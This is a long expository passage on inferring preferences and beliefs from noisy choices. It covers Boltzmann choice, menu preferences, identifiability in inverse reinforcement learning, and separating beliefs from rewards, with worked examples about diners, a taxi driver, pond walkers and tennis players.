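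Fudenberg and Strzalecki correct this by subtracting κ ln n (in units where the temperature is 1) from the value of a menu with n options, where κ measures how much the agent dislikes long menus. Setting κ = 0 gives the standard economic model. At κ = 1, a duplicate adds nothing to the menu's value. Since the subtraction is the same whichever dish Rosa orders, κ doesn't affect her orders, and the observer has to infer κ from her choice of menus. That choice is also random in their model, so she counts as preferring the menu she picks more than half the time.

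A κ of 1 can also be interpreted to mean that Rosa would order at random without effort, and has to make an effort to make better orders more likely. If the disutility of that effort is the relative entropy between her choice probabilities and an even split, she again orders steak 75% of the time. The menu with both dishes is worth ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 to her, so adding salad to a steak-only menu lowers its value by 0.41. This is more than the 0.27 drop when she simply anticipates errors, because she also has to make an effort to avoid them.

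Rosa wants salad added to the steak-only menu if κ is below about 0.42 and wants it kept off if κ is higher. The same threshold applies to an example from Fudenberg and Strzalecki, who ignore price differences and consider a reader who can subscribe to a magazine or decide about each issue separately. If the reader would skip a quarter of the issues, she is more likely than not to subscribe when κ is above the threshold. The threshold is the same because a subscription removes the option to skip an issue, which she would take as often as Rosa would choose salad.

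κ also affects when people want to decide. With two equally good dishes, the act of choosing is worth (1 − κ) ln 2 to Rosa at the moment she chooses. If κ is below 1, this is a benefit, and since she is impatient she wants it early, so she would like to order months ahead. If κ is above 1, choosing is a burden and she puts it off. Clara also prefers to wait, but only because she doesn't yet know what she will want. With κ = 0, as in most empirical work, an agent always prefers to decide early, which is the opposite of what we would expect from someone uncertain about her future tastes.

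### Temperature and the size of values

Choice frequencies identify only the ratio of utility to temperature. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that this is why letting the size of the noise vary wouldn't make their model more general. Suppose Sam values steak 11 units more than salad and has a temperature of 10. He chooses with the same frequencies as Rosa from every menu of the two dishes and their mixtures. We can't tell from his orders whether he cares ten times as much as Rosa and is ten times as careless, or is just like her.

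We can use money as a common unit. If Rosa splits her orders evenly when steak carries a 5 dollar surcharge, steak's advantage is worth 5 dollars to her and her temperature is 5/ln 3, or about 4.55 dollars. If Sam needs a surcharge of 50 dollars, his temperature is about 45.50 dollars. We can then compare how much money each would give up for steak. To compare how much steak matters to them, we also have to assume that a dollar is worth the same to both, which we can't infer from their orders.

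The temperature may also change between occasions. If Rosa orders steak 75% of the time on quiet evenings and 63% on busy ones, steak's advantage may be half as large on busy evenings, or her temperature may be twice as high. An observer who assumes a constant temperature will attribute all the change to her values.

The temperature therefore makes it harder to separate beliefs from values. Ann values the 10-dollar rain ticket at 1 more than a sure 4 dollars, and Bea values it at 1.5 more. If both follow Boltzmann choice at a temperature of 1, Ann takes the ticket 73% of the time and Bea 82%. But if Bea's temperature is 1.5, she also takes it 73% of the time, and her choice frequencies match Ann's on every menu of bets. An observer who fixed the temperature at 1 for both would learn only the overall size of their values, not their beliefs, because the rescaling works for noisy choice too.

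### Wanting fewer options because of expected mistakes

A Rosa who anticipates her errors values a menu at

V(A) = Σ_b P(b | A) · u(b),

the average value of what she expects to order. This is a model of anticipated stochastic choice, and it explains why someone might want to commit herself even though nothing tempts her. Rosa prefers a restaurant without salad because she might order it by mistake. Fudenberg and Strzalecki write that they would themselves sometimes prefer a menu with one great option to a menu that also has several awful ones, since choosing takes effort and people make mistakes.

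In this model, Rosa's ranking of menus reveals what she believes about her own behaviour. Suppose steak is better than salad by g, and she expects to order the wrong dish with probability e. Adding salad to a steak-only menu lowers the menu's value to her by eg, and adding steak to a salad-only menu raises it by (1 − e)g. The ratio of the loss to the gain is e/(1 − e), whatever g is. If the loss is one ninth of the gain, she expects to err 10% of the time. If she actually orders salad on 25% of evenings, she underestimates how often she errs.

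This relies on a single constant preference, like Le Yaouanq's method for people who give in to temptation. It wouldn't work for Clara or Fay, whose two gaps can differ.

Rosa's wish to remove salad looks like Hana's wish to avoid cake, but the two explanations imply different ordering patterns. With Boltzmann errors, the dish Rosa orders more often is always the one she would choose if she could have only one. Hana may order cake most of the time and still prefer a restaurant that serves only salad to one that serves only cake. Boltzmann errors can't explain that, or even her ordering each dish half the time, as she did when she overestimated her willpower, because they would produce an even split only if she valued the two equally.

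Errors also limit how much harm one extra option can do. If a restaurant adds a dish that is worse by g to a one-dish menu, the expected loss is g/(1 + exp(g/T)). This loss is small when g is small, because the mistake hardly matters, and when g is large, because the agent rarely makes it. It is never more than about 0.28 times the temperature. At a temperature of 1, Rosa's expected loss from adding a dish that was worse by 5 would be only 0.03, compared with 0.27 from adding salad.

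Adding many mediocre dishes can lower a menu's value much more. If the menu has one steak and nine kinds of salad, each as good as the original salad, Rosa gets the steak only a quarter of the time, and the menu is worth 0.27 to her, compared with 1.10 for the steak alone. A craving need not work this way, since listing nine cakes instead of one wouldn't necessarily make Hana more likely to give in.

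Few of the workers in Dean and McNeill's experiment ever preferred a smaller menu. This is weak evidence against anticipated errors, because the menus had at most two targets, and the expected cost of choosing the wrong one may have been less than a cent.

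## Inverse reinforcement learning when the agent's beliefs are taken as known

Inverse reinforcement learning usually deals with agents whose actions affect what they can do later, whereas Rosa's order on one evening did not affect what she could order on the next. A taxi driver who heads for the airport may enjoy the drive, or she may dislike it but expect good fares when she arrives. To learn her values, an observer has to separate the reward she gets now from the rewards she expects later.

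The standard setting is a Markov decision process, in which the agent is in one of several states at each step. A state here is a situation that both the agent and the observer can see, such as being at the airport. In state s, the agent takes an action a, gets a reward r(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward that arrives one step later counts β times as much, where the discount factor β is less than 1.

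Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 2000. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the agent's policy (how often it takes each action in each state), and wants to find the reward r. If the agent always acts optimally, many rewards fit its policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the reward depended only on the state, and chose the one that most sharply separated the observed policy from the alternatives. However, the agent's behaviour doesn't show that this reward is the right one.

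Observers usually assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the transition probabilities observers estimate by counting where each action led. Even if this assumption holds, the agent's behaviour leaves much of its reward function undetermined.

### What a Boltzmann policy reveals

Noisy behaviour reveals more than optimal behaviour, because the frequencies show how close the options are in value. Suppose the agent follows Boltzmann choice with temperature T and takes the future into account. The value of an action is

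Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = T ln Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/T).

The first sum runs over next states and the second over the actions available in s. Together, the two equations make up the soft Bellman equation. V(s) is the same log-sum that gave the value of Rosa's menus, so the value of being in a state equals the value of a menu of its actions. The agent takes action a with probability π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T).

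The frequencies fix the differences between action values within each state, but not their level. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly what this leaves open. Rearranging the equations gives

r(s, a) = T ln π(a | s) + V(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

They prove that for any choice of V, the formula gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has V as its state values. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent frequencies, so n numbers remain free.

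Any two rewards that fit therefore differ by a function h of the state:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s).

This change is called potential shaping. It adds an amount to the agent's reward for arriving in a state and subtracts that amount on the next step, scaled up to offset discounting. Whatever path the agent takes, these additions and subtractions cancel, apart from a fixed amount that depends on its starting state.

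Tess drives a taxi and is always either in the city centre or at the airport. In each place she can take a local job or go to the other place. She drives to the airport empty, but carries a passenger on the way back. Her temperature is 1 and, to keep the numbers simple, her discount factor is 0.5 per trip. The table shows how often she takes each action, her actual rewards, and two other reward functions that fit her behaviour exactly.

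| Place and action | Share of choices there | Tess's reward | ln π(a given s) | Reward if local jobs are assumed to be worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre: local job | 50% | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Centre: drive empty to the airport | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| Airport: local job | 75% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 0 |
| Airport: carry a passenger to the centre | 25% | 0.69 | −1.39 | −1.50 |

With her actual rewards, being in the centre is worth 1.39 to her and being at the airport 2.77. A local job in the centre is worth 0 + 0.5 × 1.39, and the empty drive is worth −0.69 + 0.5 × 2.77. Both come to about 0.69, so she chooses each half the time. At the airport, a local job is worth 1.10 more than the trip back, so she takes the local job three times as often.

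### A reward that fits and then mispredicts

The column of logarithms comes from setting V to zero everywhere. With ln π as the reward, the exponentials of the rewards in each state are the choice probabilities, which sum to one, so every state is worth ln 1 = 0. On this reading Tess is myopic. She has no reason to care where she goes next, and she picks each action exactly as often as she does now. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this assumption.

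Suppose Tess signs a contract with a hotel that makes all her local jobs in the centre end at the airport. Both of her options in the centre now lead to the same place, so only the immediate rewards matter. The job is worth 0.69 more to her than driving empty, so she drives empty a third of the time. An observer who uses ln π predicts that she will still drive empty half the time.

Other rewards that fit her earlier behaviour give even worse predictions. If we add potential shaping with h = 0 in the centre and h = k at the airport, the reward for driving empty rises by 0.5k and the reward for a local job in the centre doesn't change. Her earlier behaviour is consistent with any k, so the observer's prediction for the new contract can range from her almost never driving empty (large negative k) to her nearly always doing so (large positive k).

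The error comes from attaching future value to the action instead of to the next state. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping takes the form r(s, a, s′) + βh(s′) − h(s). The loan then depends on where Tess ends up, so both options in the centre bring the same loan under the new contract and the prediction is correct.

But rewards of this kind allow another change, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls S′-redistribution. It moves reward between possible next states while keeping each action's expected reward the same. If half of Tess's local jobs ended at the airport, we couldn't tell whether she got 2 from those jobs and 0 from the rest, or 1 from every job. Transitions that never occur can have any reward. Before the contract, no local job in the centre ended at the airport, so her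 behaviour couldn't show how much she would like one that did.

Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because all rewards consistent with the behaviour rank every policy in the same order. An adviser looking for a better routine for Tess under the old conditions would therefore give the same advice whichever of these rewards they used.

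If the transition probabilities change, there is no such guarantee. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. However small the change in the transition probabilities, we can find two rewards that both fitted the old behaviour but whose distance in the new environment is as close to 1 as we like. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes.

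These are worst cases. After a small change, a rival reward leads to large errors only if it is extreme. If 1% of Tess's local jobs in the centre began to end at the airport, a rival reward with potential k would give an error of 0.5 × 0.01 × k in the value of those jobs. An error of 1 would require a k of 200, which means that Tess gets about 99 from driving to the airport empty and about −99 from a local job there. An observer who can rule out rewards of that size can still make reasonable predictions after small changes.

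### Ways to fix the missing numbers

If the observer knows the reward for one action in each state, Cao and colleagues' formula determines the rest. Call the known action an anchor and write it a₀. Then

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − T ln π(a₀ | s) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′).

Each state has one such equation, and because β is less than 1, the equations have a unique solution. Suppose the observer knows that local jobs are worth 0 to Tess in the centre and 1.10 at the airport. The equation for the centre is V = 0 + 0.69 + 0.5V, which gives V = 1.39, and the equation for the airport is V = 1.10 + 0.29 + 0.5V, which gives V = 2.77. Substituting these values into the formula for r gives her actual rewards for the other two actions.

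An anchor that the observer merely assumes can make predictions worse. The last column of the table shows the rewards the observer infers after setting the reward for local jobs to zero in both places. Tess then seems to enjoy driving empty and to hate carrying passengers back. With these rewards, the observer would predict that she drives empty 60% of the time under the hotel contract, which is further from the truth than the prediction from ln π. Setting the reward for local jobs to zero is a convention, like treating a dollar as worth the same in rain and in dry weather, and the unique answer it gives is not necessarily correct.

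A second environment can replace the anchors. Under the hotel contract, Tess drives empty a third of the time, so the observer learns that a job in the centre is worth 0.69 more to her than the empty drive. Before the contract, she split her choices evenly, so the prospect of being at the airport must have made up for that difference. Being there was therefore worth 0.69 ÷ 0.5 = 1.39 more to her than being in the centre. The observer now knows all four rewards up to a shared additive constant, which doesn't affect her choices as long as she can't end her shift early.

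Cao and colleagues prove that this works when the agent has the same rewards in both environments and the environments differ enough. The observer will miss a change in the rewards only if it amounts to potential shaping in both environments at once. The exact condition is that

w(s) − β Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − β̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

only if w or w̃ is constant. The tildes mark the second environment, which may have a different discount factor, different transition probabilities or both. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the rewards.

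In a simulation with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues gave an algorithm the exact policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95. From each of six random starting points, the algorithm found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy that the agent's true rewards produce with a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm recovered those rewards up to a constant, with small numerical errors. Outside a simulation, the observer would have to find a more impatient agent with the same tastes, or something that changes one agent's patience but not its tastes.

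An approaching deadline has a similar effect. On the last trip of her shift, Tess has no future trips to consider. If she doesn't care where she finishes, she drives empty from the centre 33% of the time, and at the airport she takes a local job 60% of the time. With one more trip to come, she drives empty from the centre 48% of the time. An observer can infer the differences between rewards within each place from her choices on the last trip, and can infer from the rise from 33% to 48% how much more a final trip is worth to her if it starts at the airport. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that an observer can use such data to identify the rewards up to a constant, provided that the rewards don't change during the shift and the observer knows how much the agent values each place it could finish in. If Tess lived near the airport, an observer who overlooked this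 would think she enjoyed driving there.

Neither a second environment nor a deadline helps if the agent can't influence where it goes. If a dispatcher decided where Tess went after each trip, her choices would show which job she preferred in each place, but not whether she would rather be in the centre or at the airport.

The observer could also assume, as Ng and Russell did, that her reward depends only on where she is. Her behaviour can refute this. Her even split in the centre would mean that she valued the two places equally, but her 3-to-1 odds at the airport would mean that she valued being there 2.20 more.

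### When the behavioural model is wrong

All these calculations assume that Tess follows the soft Bellman equation. Skalse and Abate compare this model with another common one, in which the agent also makes Boltzmann choices but values each action as if it would behave optimally from then on. In the terms used for Rosa, the soft Bellman agent enjoys its taste shocks, while the other doesn't anticipate its own errors.

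Both models leave the same ambiguity when they are correct, but an observer who applies the wrong one can draw a false conclusion. With Tess's actual rewards, the plan that earns the most is to drive to the airport at once and stay there, which is worth −0.69 + 0.5 × 2.20 = 0.41, compared with 0.20 if she takes one more job in the centre first. She still splits her choices evenly because the shocks are worth more to her in the centre, where her options are evenly matched (0.69 per choice, against 0.56 at the airport). An observer who assumed that she ignored future shocks would wrongly conclude from the even split that driving to the airport at once was no better than taking another job.

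Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model are harmless. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error in either Boltzmann model is a wrong temperature, which just multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the observer only needs to find the optimal policy, the Boltzmann model with unanticipated errors also works for any agent that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. A model that assumes the agent is perfectly optimal has no harmless errors.

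Errors about the environment are more serious. If the observer uses slightly wrong transition probabilities or a slightly wrong discount factor, the reward it infers may be about 0.5 from the true one on Skalse and Abate's scale, a distance they describe as very large. The transition probabilities here are the ones the agent plans with, so an observer who assumes the agent knows the true probabilities can infer the wrong reward when the agent's beliefs are slightly mistaken.

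Small errors in the estimated policy can also lead to large errors in the reward, but the proof relies on agents who are nearly indifferent among all their actions. For such an agent, a few chance choices could reverse the inferred ranking. Errors may be smaller in practice than in these worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model led to large errors in the reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

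### States as menus

When Tess drives to the airport, she exchanges the options in the centre for those at the airport, so a record of her trips contains some of the information in a ranking of menus. An observer who knows the immediate rewards can infer from her choices in the centre that the airport's menu is worth 1.39 more to her than the centre's.

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study sequences of choices in which each option provides something to consume now and a menu for the next period. In their Bayesian version of the model, the agent values consuming z and then facing menu A at

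Uₜ(z, A) = uₜ(z) + δₜ E[max Uₜ₊₁(p) over p in A].

Here uₜ is the agent's current taste, δₜ is a discount factor, and the expectation uses what the agent knows in period t. Tastes can change, and today's taste can help predict tomorrow's. The soft Bellman equation instead gives every action a new, independent shock, even one that only waits.

The difference matters when someone can either have a dish now or wait and then choose between it and a second dish. If only consumption is subject to shocks, waiting is valuable because she may come to prefer the second dish, but she may wait for reasons unrelated to either dish if waiting has its own shock. Frick and colleagues show that if the agent follows their model, an observer who fits the model with independent action shocks to this problem will overestimate her patience.

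Sequences of choices can also show whether tastes persist. If a restaurant's customers split 75/25 between steak and salad because each has a fixed taste, everyone who orders salad tonight will order it again tomorrow. If each customer's taste is instead drawn independently every evening, three quarters of tonight's salad eaters will order steak tomorrow. Under the soft Bellman equation, an agent's earlier choices should not help predict its next one once we know its current state, so persistent tastes would be evidence against that model.

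In Frick and colleagues' model, past choices can predict later ones only through what they reveal about tastes. Suppose a shop adds a third brand that attracts some buyers of brand y but no buyers of brand x. The same people still choose x, so the model predicts that their choices in the next period will also be the same. The model would be wrong if merely seeing the third brand made buyers of x more likely to buy it later.

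Because people select their own menus, we can't treat their later choices as if someone had assigned the menus at random. In an example from Frick and colleagues, parents choose between two primary schools and then decide on after-school care. At both schools they can keep the child at home or pay for a private centre, and the first school also offers a cheaper programme. The private centre attracts 30% of parents at the first school but only 20% at the second, although an extra option should never make an existing one more popular. Perhaps parents who can't easily keep a child at home tend to choose the first school.

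We never see what parents at the first school would do without the cheaper programme. But if the school allocates places by lottery, some parents who applied there end up at the second school. Under expected utility, the same parents apply whether admission is certain or decided by lottery, so the losers' choices show what the winners would have done with the shorter menu. Ahn and Sarver's model avoids this problem because their agent chooses a menu before she has any private information about her later taste.

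Even data on every sequence of menus wouldn't identify the discount factors in the formula above, because we can double δₜ and halve all the utilities that follow without changing any choice. The discount factors are identified if the agent has one fixed taste that she gradually learns about, since her utilities then have the same scale in every period. The menu data also wouldn't reveal Fay's mistake about how often she would want steak, because the strength of her later tastes can still vary.

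Frick and colleagues assume that the observer has choice frequencies from every decision tree an experimenter could build, but an ordinary trajectory comes from only one. It may never include a choice between two menus that differ only by one option. Tess, for example, never chooses between the airport as it is and an airport with no passengers for the centre. The soft Bellman equation implies that removing those passengers would lower the value to her of being at the airport by 0.58, from 2.77 to 2.20. But if her trips back are mistakes that she foresees, she may prefer an airport without those passengers, as Rosa preferred a restaurant without salad. To find out, an observer would have to offer her that choice before she set off.

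## Inverse reinforcement learning when the beliefs must be inferred too

An observer can work out Tess's rewards only by assuming that she knows where each trip will take her. That is reasonable for a taxi driver on a familiar route, but people are often wrong about where their actions will lead. Without that assumption, her transition beliefs (the probabilities she gives to each possible next state after an action) are also unknown.

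Rawat and Rust count one discount factor, n(k − 1) rewards and n²k transition probabilities as unknowns in a problem with n states and k actions, but only n(k − 1) free choice frequencies. The count of rewards assumes that the observer knows one reward in each state. For Tess, this makes 11 unknowns and two frequencies. Her transition probabilities must sum to one for each action in each state, which removes four unknowns and leaves seven. With ten states and five actions, as in Cao and colleagues' simulation, there are 541 unknowns and 40 frequencies. Assuming rational expectations removes the 500 unknowns that are transition probabilities.

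### Two walkers and a frozen pond

Uma walks to work every winter morning. She can cross a frozen pond or go the long way round, which takes more time and lowers her utility by 2. Crossing lowers her utility by 10 if she falls and by nothing otherwise. She thinks she has a 10% chance of falling, so she expects crossing to lower her utility by 1. If she follows Boltzmann choice with a temperature of 1, her log odds of crossing are 2 − 1 = 1, and she crosses on 73% of mornings.

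Vic thinks he has a 50% chance of falling, but he would lose only 2 if he fell. His expected loss is also 1, so he too crosses on 73% of mornings, as does anyone whose belief q and loss L satisfy qL = 1. If the pain comes a day later, the product also includes the discount factor. Someone who expects to fall half the time, would lose 4 from a fall, and cares half as much about tomorrow as about today would therefore cross just as often.

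Suppose the true risk is 50%. An observer who assumes rational expectations will infer that each walker loses 2 from a fall, which is right for Vic but only a fifth of the true value for Uma. If the council could make the pond safe at a cost of 3 per crossing, the observer would advise against it in both cases. But at the true risk, Uma loses an average of 5 per crossing, which is more than the cost of making the pond safe.

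If both of them are told the true risk and believe it, Vic crosses as often as before. Uma now expects to lose 5 by crossing, so her log odds fall to −3 and she crosses on only 5% of mornings. The observer would have predicted no change. If the true risk had been 10%, Uma would have crossed as often as before, and Vic would have crossed on 86% of mornings instead of 73%.

Uma may also learn the risk by falling. Once she estimates it at 20%, she will cross on half the mornings. An observer who assumes she knew the risk all along will conclude that her disutility from a fall has doubled from 2 to 4, when only her belief has changed.

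The observer can also separate belief from loss by adding a reward of known size. Suppose the observer pays each walker b after every fall, measured in the same units as their losses. The log odds of crossing become

(2 − q(L − b))/T.

Raising b by 1 raises the log odds by q/T, whatever the loss. If T is 1, a payment of 1 raises Uma's share of crossings from 73% to 75% and Vic's from 73% to 82%. An observer who doesn't know T can infer it by adding a toll to the long way round, just as the surcharge on steak was used to infer Rosa's temperature. Once the observer knows q and T, they can calculate L from the original crossings.

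This works only if the payment is worth the same to someone who has just fallen as to someone who hasn't. If money were worth twice as much to Uma after a fall, perhaps because she had to pay for a taxi, the observer would put her belief at 20% instead of 10%. The same difficulty arose with the paralysed man's wife and her insurance policy. Anyone who infers beliefs by treating the reward as known needs a good reason to think that it is.

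### Tennis players who want to win, or to enjoy the rally

Professional tennis seems to offer such a reason, since a lot of money depends on winning. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. To win a service game, a player needs at least four points and a two-point lead. The unknown beliefs are about the server's chances of landing a serve in each direction and of winning the point if it lands.

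Even with a known reward, there are too many beliefs to estimate separately. The chances may depend on the score and on where the last two first serves went, which gives 324 states. An unrestricted model would need 4,536 parameters for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues used a simpler model with 44 parameters, 32 for the chances and 12 for where the server aims. The beliefs they infer therefore depend on this simplification as well as on the reward.

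Anderson and colleagues estimated the chances in two ways. One estimate used only what happened after each serve. The other also assumed that the server's choices were nearly the best ones given those chances, and they interpret it as the server's beliefs. The two estimates differed, so they used the one from outcomes to calculate how each player should have served. Against Djokovic on hard courts, Nadal could have won 92% of his service games instead of 71%, and Federer 88% instead of 82%. These figures assume that Djokovic wouldn't adapt, though he eventually would. The gains are large partly because small improvements on each point accumulate over a game. For example, a server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises his chance of winning the game to 62%.

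Random errors in the estimates could make the calculated strategy look better than it is, so Anderson and colleagues tested it against 500 random variations of the estimated chances and still found significant gains. They rejected the hypothesis that players were already serving as well as they could in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they studied.

They attribute the losses mainly to incorrect beliefs. A server who knew the true chances but planned only to the end of the current point would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game. With either way of planning, Nadal would win about 92% of his service games against Djokovic. So this kind of shortsightedness can't explain much of the loss.

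The inferred beliefs still depend on how far ahead we assume players plan. If we assume Nadal plans the whole game when he serves to Federer, his estimated beliefs imply that he will win 64% of his service games. If we assume he plans only the current point, they imply 81%. He actually won 79%. The model with whole-game planning fits most pairs badly, so the more pessimistic beliefs probably come from assuming the wrong planning horizon. The estimates also have to fit the outcomes of the serves as well as players' choices, which pulls them towards the true chances, so a player's real beliefs could be further from the truth.

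Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same database of matches but reverses the assumptions. He assumes that players know their chances and choose perfectly, but may care how they win. He studies how much risk they take when serving. A risky serve lands in less often but is harder to return.

Let x be the probability that a serve lands in. When it does, the server wins the point without a return with probability f(x) and after a longer rally with probability k(x). Dupuy assumes that the server values serves by

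x · (f(x) + βk(x)),

together with the value of a second serve if the first one misses. If β is above 1, the server prefers to win by a rally. Dupuy finds such a preference in 119 of 151 players, and it is statistically significant in 76. Only three have a significant preference in the other direction. He calculates that a player without this taste would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points on his serve, worth an extra $33,000 in expected prize money at the US Open.

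But β multiplies a probability, so it could equally describe a mistaken belief. Suppose a player wins 30% of points in a rally after his serve lands in, and values those points 1.1 times as much as the others. He will serve exactly like a player who values all points equally but overestimates his success in rallies by a tenth at every level of risk, thinking he wins 33%. Dupuy calls f(x) + βk(x) the "perceived" probability of winning.

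Dupuy offers other evidence that players enjoy rallies. Players often say that they want to enjoy themselves, and top players spend about 90% of their training time on baseline rallies, although servers win about 45% of their points on unreturned serves. However, a player who overestimated the importance of rallies would also practise them too much. Showing players their true chances would be more informative. Those with mistaken beliefs should then start taking more risks, while those who enjoy rallies should carry on.

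The same doubt applies to Anderson and colleagues' conclusion. A server who liked hitting the ball in a certain direction, or hated missing in front of a crowd, could lose games he knew how to win. A professional mostly wants to win, but when his options differ only slightly in their chances of success, a small additional preference can determine which one he chooses.

### Inferring what a player thinks the controls do

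Someone who keeps crashing a simulated spacecraft has probably misunderstood the controls, though they may want to crash. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) propose learning such misunderstandings from tasks whose rewards the observer knows. They look for the transition beliefs that make the person's actions most probable under the soft Bellman equation. The observer can then use these beliefs to infer what the person wants in a new task.

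A single task may not be enough to infer a person's beliefs. If someone is trying to reach a door, the observer can explain whatever button he presses by supposing that he thinks it leads straight there. When he heads for a different door, the same belief no longer explains his actions. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and assume that the person's beliefs stay the same across them. They also try restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some available action could produce. This sometimes helps, but it doesn't always help when the person's beliefs are very far from reality.

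In a test of the method, simulated users moved around a seven-by-seven grid with scrambled controls. For example, a user might press left to go left but move down instead. Any of the 49 squares could be the target. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks rose. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used these beliefs, but failed when it assumed that the users understood the real controls.

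Reddy and colleagues also tried a method that learned beliefs and rewards at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Their own method can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to learn.

They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five attempts at each of nine landing sites. The players' actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, where the forces were smaller. Reddy and colleagues built an assistant that calculated where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would have the most similar effect in the real one. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less.

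The assistant's success doesn't prove that players held false beliefs about the game's speed. Someone who knew the speed but reacted late might play the same way, and the assistant would help him too, since it reduced the craft's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. An observer could test this by pausing the game and asking players where the craft will be a second later. If they predict correctly but still crash, their beliefs about its motion are probably not the problem.

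### Joint inference and the role of the prior

An observer who knows neither a person's beliefs nor their rewards can start with a probability for every combination of the two and update on the person's actions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for simulated people choosing where to eat. The observer's prior covers what the person likes, what they believe, how noisily they choose and whether they give in to temptation.

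In one example, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. She may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or she may have taken the long route to avoid being tempted by a doughnut shop. The calculation considers her possible beliefs and tastes together. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route gives no information about how much she likes them.

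Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They asked 40 people to explain the long route and 31 to explain a similar route that ended at a doughnut shop. In both cases, the three kinds of explanation people gave most often were also the three that scored highest in the model. This shows that the model captures how people interpret such behaviour, but people may share its errors. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for further work.

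The posterior can look informative even when the data can't separate the explanations. Suppose an observer has watched one of the walkers long enough to be certain that qL = 1. Like Evans and colleagues, the observer starts with independent uniform priors on bounded intervals, here from 0 to 1 for q and from 0 to some maximum M for L. The posterior density of q is then proportional to 1/q between 1/M and 1, and its median is 1/√M. If M is 4, the median belief is 50%, which implies a loss of 2. If M is 100, the median belief is 10%, which implies a loss of 10. The walker's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the median suggests Vic under one prior and Uma under the other, and more observation wouldn't change this because qL is already known.

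The inferred preferences also depend on the prior over noise. In another of Evans and colleagues' examples, a person chooses a doughnut shop in two episodes and a vegetarian café in one. Their model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café and sometimes gives in to temptation. This probability rises when the prior gives less weight to very noisy choice. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% thought that she preferred the café.

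Psychologists use similar calculations to study how people understand one another. Chris Baker and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, which covered beliefs, desires and what a person can see. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out a related scheme. For a single action, and a situation s that the observer can't see, the probability of a goal g and a belief b is

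P(g, b | a) ∝ Σₛ P(g) · P(s) · P(b | s) · P(a | b, g).

The action affects only the last factor, and the others are the observer's prior. After each further action, the observer multiplies again by the probability of that action. If two combinations of goal and belief always give the person's actions the same probabilities, observing more actions will not change their relative plausibility. Only information about the situation or the goal could change it.

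The paper then simplifies the problem by assuming that the person knows the situation perfectly, so the observer has to infer only the goal and the situation. This can be useful, since a visitor who sees that a local fisherman always avoids the left side of the pond may conclude that the ice there is thin. But this is the rational expectations assumption again, and the visitor will be wrong about the ice if the fisherman is mistaken.

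Another approach is to state either an agent's beliefs or its desires and ask about the other, although an observer in ordinary life is told neither. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a benchmark for reasoning about other minds, includes questions of this kind about people looking for objects. In one case, a person passes a container without checking it, fails to find the object elsewhere, and still doesn't go back. Given that she wants the object, she probably doesn't think it is in the container. Other questions state what she believes and ask what she wants.

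### Asking people what they expect

Economists can sometimes use surveys to find out what people believe. Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should measure people's expectations as probabilities instead of assuming them. If Uma says she has a 10% chance of falling, the observer can divide her expected loss of 1 by 0.1 to find that her loss from a fall would be 10, without knowing the true risk.

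*Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) cites work that uses expectations data to study choices of occupation and birth control. It also cites tests of rational expectations, from as early as 1986, that use such data to compare what people expected with what happened. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023) mentions more recent studies of income, including one that uses data on expectations and later earnings in Denmark and another on how expectations change in India and Colombia.

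The last of these papers uses measured beliefs to split the effect of a policy into two parts. A tax changes how much money someone has now, and may also change how much they expect to have later. With data on beliefs, researchers can estimate the first effect while holding expectations constant, then estimate the effect of the change in expectations.

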